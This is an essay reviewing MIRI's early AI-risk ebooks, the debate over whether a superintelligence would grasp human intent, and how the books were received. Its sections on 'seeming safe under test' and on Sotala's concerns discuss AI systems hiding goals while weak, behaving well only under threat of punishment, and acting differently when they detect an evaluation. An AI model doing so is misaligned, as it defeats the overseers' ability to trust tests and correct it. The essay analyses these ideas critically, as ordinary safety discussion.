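The same limits apply as in Muehlhauser's book, and the standard is much lower for an AI without unlimited power and fixed goals. An AI that runs a power grid, and that its operators can switch off, needs a good deal of information about electricity and safety but very little about the good life. The error count is also outdated, because engineers write comparatively little code for a modern AI system, and its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can count the mistakes in those numbers by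 the line. The problem is different but no easier, because a programmer can at least read a faulty line of code.

Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Sotala, warns readers not to count on experts to say when to start worrying. Experts have called AI impossible, called it imminent and taken most positions in between. This is a fair reason to ignore anyone who confidently puts the danger centuries away, but it counts equally against confident forecasts of machine dominance. Armstrong is more careful about this in his summary than in the passage about the three skills. He grants in the summary that AIs may never become so powerful, and that powerful ones may not be dangerous. He says only that such power and the danger from it are both probable enough to take seriously, without putting a number on either.

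The book closes by asking for help. Most AI researchers were trying to build an AI and very few were trying to make one safe, and Armstrong wanted more people working on both the design and the policy.

### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Many readers of the murderous spam filter example think that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would surely be clever enough to see that nobody wanted that. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made this reaction into an argument in early 2014, around the time Armstrong's book came out.

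Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* attacks stories like Armstrong's. In one of them, told by the psychologist Gary Marcus in the *New Yorker*, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds the story incoherent. If a person proposed to make humanity happy by forcibly rewiring everyone's brain, others would see it as a sign of insanity, yet the story treats it as compatible with superintelligence.

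Loosemore traces the mistake to a picture of AI as a logic engine with a list of goals written as sentences and a number for how good each outcome is. In these stories, the machine never doubts its own conclusions, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a real superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its knowledge changes and that its reasoning can go wrong. If its engineers told it that it had misunderstood happiness, it would treat their protest as evidence. Loosemore prefers a design in which a huge number of small elements settle on an answer together, each weakly influencing the others, so that no single sentence can mislead the whole system. He notes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion humans are examples of the second.

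Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* explains the point with a series of tests. Programmers ask an AI to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, and defend its choice of words in the first line. Each task requires more knowledge of what the speaker has in mind than the last. An AI that could pass all of them and then take "make people happy" to mean putting them on a dopamine drip would have to lose its grasp of context at the last moment. An AI that really lacked this grasp would have failed much earlier, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

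Armstrong replies briefly in the *AI risk, executive summary*. The AI may understand perfectly well that its programmers did not want everyone dead, but it has "no motivation to go along with the spirit of the law", because they programmed in only the letter. It can understand a wish without wanting to grant it, as a con man does with his victims.

A longer version of this reply depends on timing. Programmers write the goals of an early and fairly stupid AI, which later improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence could explain what they should have written, but by then it already has the goals they did write and no reason to change them. Telling the early AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to work them out doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to specify in advance what counts as good values, and a mistake there sends the machine towards the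 wrong ones. A program that reasons badly also fails at its tasks and can correct itself, but nothing in the world automatically corrects a program with the wrong morals.

Loosemore had considered part of this. Yudkowsky had accepted that an AI should check its plans with its programmers, but worried that it might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would do the rewiring before it checked. This answers the story as Yudkowsky told it, but the programmers still have to make the machine want to check in all the situations where it matters. Armstrong's reply is strongest on this problem of motivation.

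The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of machine. A machine whose goals are written in a separate line of code can represent human wishes with complete accuracy and still pursue the coded goals. It is much less obvious that a system's goals would diverge from its understanding of human wishes if it learned its goals and concepts together from the same experience.

In 2015, Sotala, who had defended MIRI's position in earlier papers, separated two claims that MIRI had run together. The first is that an AI can do harm without malice, by not caring about something people care about. He thought most people would accept this, since builders harm the ants under a new house without malice. The second is that getting an AI to care about human values is extremely hard. He concluded that stories like the dopamine drip did not prove this, but he kept a weaker version of the claim, that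 human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts.

He keeps it for reasons that don't involve literal-minded genies. An AI might gain superhuman ability while its morals were still those of a toddler. It might learn values that match human ones in every test but differ in situations no test covered. Sotala mentions someone with strong psychopathic traits who for years thought other people cried as a strategy for winning sympathy, and who was charming and successful despite wholly misunderstanding why people behave as they do. An AI might also behave well only while others can punish it, as some people do. Sotala came to think that some of humanity's best minds would probably solve the problem if they took it seriously, and that MIRI's earlier writing, including his own, had made it sound close to hopeless.

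### What language models have changed

Sotala noticed in 2015 that programs trained on simple tasks with English sentences were learning a good deal about the world as a side effect. Language models have since learned far more this way. They train on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of what people want, fear and take for granted. A model asked to get rid of somebody's spam will not suggest killing the sender, even though no programmer wrote a rule against it.

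Developers now rely on this. OpenAI's Model Spec describes in ordinary prose how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI asks them to consider the intent and context behind a request as well as its literal wording. Armstrong had expected that programmers would have to spell out every implicit limit in code without a single mistake, but OpenAI leaves many of the limits implicit and relies on the model to infer them.

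*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that people at MIRI had expected great difficulty in producing anything that could judge outcomes roughly as a human would. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already do this, since anyone could describe a plan to it and get a sensible opinion on whether the result would be good. Barnett complained that part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI had not become more hopeful as a result. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always meant that the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences, not into its knowledge.

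Each side is half right about Armstrong. The summary distinguishes knowing from caring, so language models do not refute it. But Armstrong also wrote that a safe AI would require nearly all of moral philosophy in a form that a computer could execute. Barnett has the stronger case here, because language models can tell a decent plan from a monstrous one even though philosophers have not finished their work.

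The remaining question is what goals training gives a model. Armstrong thought an AI would pursue the literal meaning of its instructions, but language models have no such instructions built into them. Developers reward answers that people or other programs rate highly, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned the ratings. These may be the intended ones, or they may include a tendency to please the rater, which is a milder form of the happiness survey problem. A model that has learned the Model Spec can recite it in either case, so reciting it doesn't show which tendencies the model has.

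### Seeming safe under test

In one of his seven bullet points, Armstrong predicts that a dangerous AI would have a motive to seem safe in any controlled training setting. It could not achieve its goals if someone switched it off, so while it was weak it would hide those goals and give every assurance that all was well. If he is right, good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence of safety the more intelligent the machine becomes.

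A machine can behave differently during a test only if it detects signs that it is being tested, and current models often do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions that the situation looks like an evaluation.

That meets one condition of Armstrong's prediction, but it leaves open whether the model has goals that it has reason to hide and whether it behaves better because of its suspicion. An honest model also has good reason to be suspicious, because test scenarios often look artificial and the model has read about such tests. Suppose that before the test someone puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and that a dangerous model would always voice suspicion while a safe one would do so 95% of the time. If the model voices suspicion, that person should raise their estimate only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 10.5%.

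It does more to weaken the good results. Suppose a test leaves passwords where a model can find them but is not supposed to use them. An older model uses them in 40 runs out of 100, and its successor in 3. The newer model may respect limits better, or it may be better at noticing when someone is checking. Evidence of deception would require giving the same model the same temptation with and without the belief that someone is watching, and finding that it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is.

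## Who read the books, and what did they do for MIRI?

People bought Muehlhauser's ebook 1,379 times between April and November 2013, or about 170 times a month, according to MIRI's review of that year's outreach. The book's website, where anyone could read the chapters free, had 2,336 unique visitors a month. That was about a twelfth of the traffic to MIRI's main site, and MIRI described the traffic to all its small sites as negligible. Neither number measures how many people read the book, because buyers could pay nothing for the direct download and never open it, and the visitor count included anyone who glanced at one page.

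There is even less information about the readership of *Smarter Than Us*. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) has one line on the book's release, no download figure, and a footnote that puts the year's income from all ebook sales at about $7,000. At the suggested price of $2.99, that would be about 2,300 copies across several titles. The estimate leaves out everyone who got the book for free or read it on the book's website. Donors gave MIRI about $1.24 million that year, so the ebooks brought in little money by comparison, but Armstrong had said the aim was mostly to give the book away.

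By early 2026, Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) had 183 ratings on the reading site Goodreads, averaging about 3.85 out of 5. Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) had 396 that spring, averaging 3.77. The difference between the averages is too small to mean anything, but Armstrong's book seems to have had more readers. Both totals are tiny for books that have been free for over a decade.

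### What readers made of them

LessWrong regulars knew that *Smarter Than Us* was not written for them. In the release thread, *"Smarter than us" is out!*, one reader had learned nothing new except that a book for complete beginners now existed. Another, who did not accept all of MIRI's arguments, called it the briefest cogent summary available and planned to give it to anyone who asked about MIRI. A third had wanted for years to see introductions of 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words. Armstrong had now supplied the 20,000-word one, and Bostrom might supply the 200,000-word one.

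Muehlhauser's readers were divided in similar ways. On Goodreads, one called the book a new weapon of choice for convincing people about AI. A reader who worked in software found every point trivial and the style fit for twelve-year-olds. Another thought the tone undermined the subject and compared the book to talking with a bright and slightly edgy person at a party. In the longest review, from 2016, a reader objected to Muehlhauser's habit of describing rational action as "winning", because it suggests that either people or machines must lose. The same reader found the chapter on the fragility of values extremely convincing and came away distressed.

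Some readers who accepted the argument did not know what to do with it. One LessWrong reader agreed that the problem was a big deal and asked what an ordinary person could do about it. Another had tried the exercise of imagining that the unwelcome belief was true, and found no comfort in it, because the belief would create a duty to drop every other interest and cause. Muehlhauser did advise readers to give money and win over influential people, but that is little guidance for a problem the book calls the most important in history.

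The request for a paperback of Armstrong's book started an argument about honesty. One commenter said that people trust printed books because publishers normally vet them, so a self-published paperback would gain trust it hadn't earned. The commenter called this "dark arts", LessWrong's term for persuasion that exploits weaknesses in people's thinking. Someone else compared it to wearing a suit to a job interview, which is also slightly misleading but bothers nobody. Others doubted that publishers check for truth, saying they mainly reject books that won't sell. An author replied that a publisher had once hired someone to check every footnote in a manuscript.

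The charge of deception was exaggerated, since MIRI openly said it had commissioned the book. But another commenter in the thread argued that a stranger who receives a book about the greatest challenge of the age, from an institute he has never heard of, will want to know who edited it and which reputable organization backs it. A paperback would not solve that problem, and the commenter planned to wait for Bostrom's hardback before recommending anything to people outside the community.

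### Goertzel's review

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a machine with general intelligence, wrote the most substantial review, *Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy*. The transhumanist *H+ Magazine* published it on 28 February 2014. Goertzel praised the booklet as lucid, elegant and free of the insider vocabulary common in MIRI's circle, but he found some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic".

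Goertzel mainly objected to the method. Armstrong and MIRI hoped to design a superintelligence that would provably stay friendly to humans even while it rewrote itself. Somebody would first have to clarify human values and state them formally enough to build into a machine. Armstrong looked to analytic philosophy for this, because it breaks questions into precisely defined parts. Goertzel did not think this kind of work was likely to save the world.

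Armstrong answered in the comments with four things he expected from the method:

- It would divide the problem into smaller ones, such as keeping an AI's goals stable or limiting its impact on the world.
- It would solve some of these wholly or partly, ideally in ways that fit any AI design.
- It would show clearly which gaps remained.
- It would expose the hidden assumptions in other people's solutions, so that researchers could discard the naive ones and improve the rest.

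This is a reasonable defence of philosophy, but the comment describes only partial solutions and a list of what is missing, whereas the book says a safe AI requires nearly all of moral philosophy. Goertzel's doubt about formalising values looks stronger now that language models have learned a good working sense of them from ordinary text. Armstrong's fourth point also still holds, because someone still has to find the assumptions behind a proposal that sounds safe. Goertzel added a rejoinder to the end of his article, and Armstrong said wearily that he had already dealt with the point several times.

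Goertzel also sent the review to a mailing list for researchers interested in general AI, where the discussion soon turned to how machines learn. A commenter on the review had argued that a reward signal carries too little information to improve a complex system quickly, and that MIRI needed to explain why this would change. Tyler (2014) replied that a machine trained by reward also has senses, and can learn that following explicit directions is a shortcut to reward. Such a machine would have some reason to listen to its supervisors, unlike Armstrong's spam filter, though perhaps only while they controlled the rewards.

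Outside these circles, the book made little impression. No major newspaper is known to have reviewed either ebook. A reader commenting on *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), a post on Amor Mundi, a blog hostile to futurists, introduced Goertzel's review as "more propaganda from the usual suspects", placing MIRI and its critic in the same camp.

James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, which describes MIRI's work in some detail, shows that the subject could attract more attention. A post on *Scientific American*'s guest blog, also titled *Our Final Invention*, discussed the book for a general audience. Muehlhauser's review of the book drew about 8,500 page views in a month, over three times the monthly visitors to the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* website, and led to at least 20 purchases.

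### Harry Potter and inferential distance

Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's annual reviews, so he was partly judging his own book in the review of 2013. He noted that the year's two ebooks had cost little and made existing material easier to access. They were too recent to have shown any effect, but he guessed they had been worth the expense.

He was more critical of the rest of MIRI's direct outreach. Staff had given talks about superintelligence to audiences of perhaps 15 to 50 people at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere. The only talks he knew had led to donations were at a summit for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to have achieved almost nothing.

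Muehlhauser blamed inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what an audience already believes and the conclusion it is asked to accept. MIRI's case has several such steps, and a listener who doesn't accept one will not follow the next. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky had presented that case directly to people interested in future technology, and Muehlhauser said their replies resembled free association.

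Yudkowsky therefore began writing for people who wanted to reason better. He wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on rationality, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. MIRI kept him on salary while he wrote new chapters, and in 2013 it gave more than 2,500 paperbacks of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies. When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had first come across MIRI. The most common answer was the novel, followed by the Sequences.

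This is weak evidence that the novel worked better than the ebooks. Muehlhauser didn't say how many people he asked, and he asked only those who had already helped. The novel had also been online for years, while his ebook was a few months old. Above all, the answers depend on how many people read each work. Suppose 100,000 people read the novel and 1 in 1,000 goes on to help MIRI, while 2,000 read an ebook and 1 in 100 does. The novel would produce 100 helpers and the ebook 20, so five out of six helpers would name the novel, even though an ebook reader was ten times as likely to help.

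Someone's first contact with MIRI also may not be what changes their mind. They might find MIRI through the novel and start donating after reading Armstrong. MIRI had better figures on the novel's paperbacks, which end partway through chapter 17. Visitors to the novel's website opened that chapter unusually often, and Muehlhauser estimated that 100 to 400 people a month were coming from the printed copies. Those visits show that people wanted to finish the story, but they may not have become interested in AI.

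Muehlhauser said that MIRI was collecting more data, which might overturn his conclusions. A year later he again called the novel surprisingly effective, but gave no figures. His distinction between direct and indirect outreach doesn't fit his own ebook very well. He counted it as direct, yet its first five chapters teach readers how to reason before they learn much about AI. He tried to cover the whole inferential distance in one short book, and nobody measured whether he succeeded.

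### The hardback from Oxford

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, MIRI had already decided to leave most public outreach to others. In June, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014) credited FHI, the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute with substantial success in outreach, which it attributed partly to their university ties and impressive advisory boards. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were responding by asking what they and their students could work on, and it wanted to answer with mathematical problems.

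A scholarly book suited this division of labour. It could address the stranger's question about credibility, and academics could assign it, cite it and argue with it in their journals. Brundage (2015), for example, reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014), an appeal for donations, listed promoting the book in the United States among the institute's current projects. MIRI also hosted Bostrom at Berkeley during his book tour and ran an online reading group.

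Goertzel (2015) thought the difference lay in presentation. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with Bostrom's book, he argued that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas. In his account, Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to feel that they belonged to an exclusive club, while Bostrom made a careful case to the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world" on themes that would normally seem like science fiction. Goertzel allowed that this summary was a little unfair to Bostrom, who had added many detailed ideas of his own. Still, Goertzel was a critic with no interest in flattering either man, and his account suggests that the ebooks were not held back by the lack of a good argument.

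*Superintelligence* plainly had a much wider reach than MIRI's two books, though there is no common measure for all three. FHI called it the highlight of its year and counted more than 1,000 media pieces about FHI's research in 2014, but an unknown share of those were about the book. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) names Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as people who readily cited *Superintelligence*. Thirteen months after *Smarter Than Us* came out, MIRI itself called *Superintelligence* the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve.

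The field then gained money and researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers and organisations such as MIRI together at a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to a widely endorsed open letter. Musk gave $10 million for research grants. MIRI received $300,000 of this directly, more than forty times its ebook earnings in 2014. When *Superintelligence* appeared, fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, by MIRI's count.

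Bostrom's book doesn't deserve all the credit. MIRI saw the conference as the turning point, while Malo (2016), in MIRI's *2015 in review*, credited both the conference and the response to Bostrom. AI was also visibly improving. Goertzel noticed that when he told people he was building a thinking machine, they had stopped calling him crazy and started asking whether Google had already done it. If Bostrom's book had come out in 2008, it might have gone unnoticed. In its cheerful account of the year, written just before a fundraiser, MIRI attributed some of the momentum to its early conferences, blogs, research and outreach, but did not mention the two ebooks.

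### What became of the ebooks

Armstrong's argument may have reached more people as an article than as a book. In August 2014 he wrote a piece for The Conversation that covered much of the same material. TechCentral, a South African technology site, republished it with a note describing *Smarter Than Us* as a "popularising booklet". Neither outlet's readership is known, but readers of a news site could come across the argument without looking for a book about AI risk.

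In its autumn 2016 appeal for donations, MIRI cited the two ebook authors for the less disputed parts of its case. It cited Armstrong for the premise that people dominate the planet through reasoning, planning and science, and Muehlhauser for its idea of intelligence. For the more disputed claims, that AI could far surpass people and that its goals could bring it into catastrophic conflict with them, MIRI cited Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and its own researchers.

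The Future of Life Institute still listed Armstrong's book in its reading guide in 2026, and MIRI's online shop still offered the ebook for any price, including zero.

MIRI returned to popular writing ten years after releasing *Smarter Than Us*. At the start of 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also thought the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and others more willing to discuss extinction. The inferential distance had shrunk, because people who had talked to a capable machine no longer needed persuading that one could exist. One reader of the announcement asked how MIRI expected to convince a much wider public with posts on LessWrong.

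Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares had joined MIRI as a researcher two months after it released Armstrong's book. The new book argues that OpenAI and other companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at everything, and that succeeding would end life on Earth. Armstrong had claimed only that the danger was too probable to dismiss. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, set aside the usual reflections on author and cultural moment because the reviewer thought the only question that mattered was whether the claim was correct.
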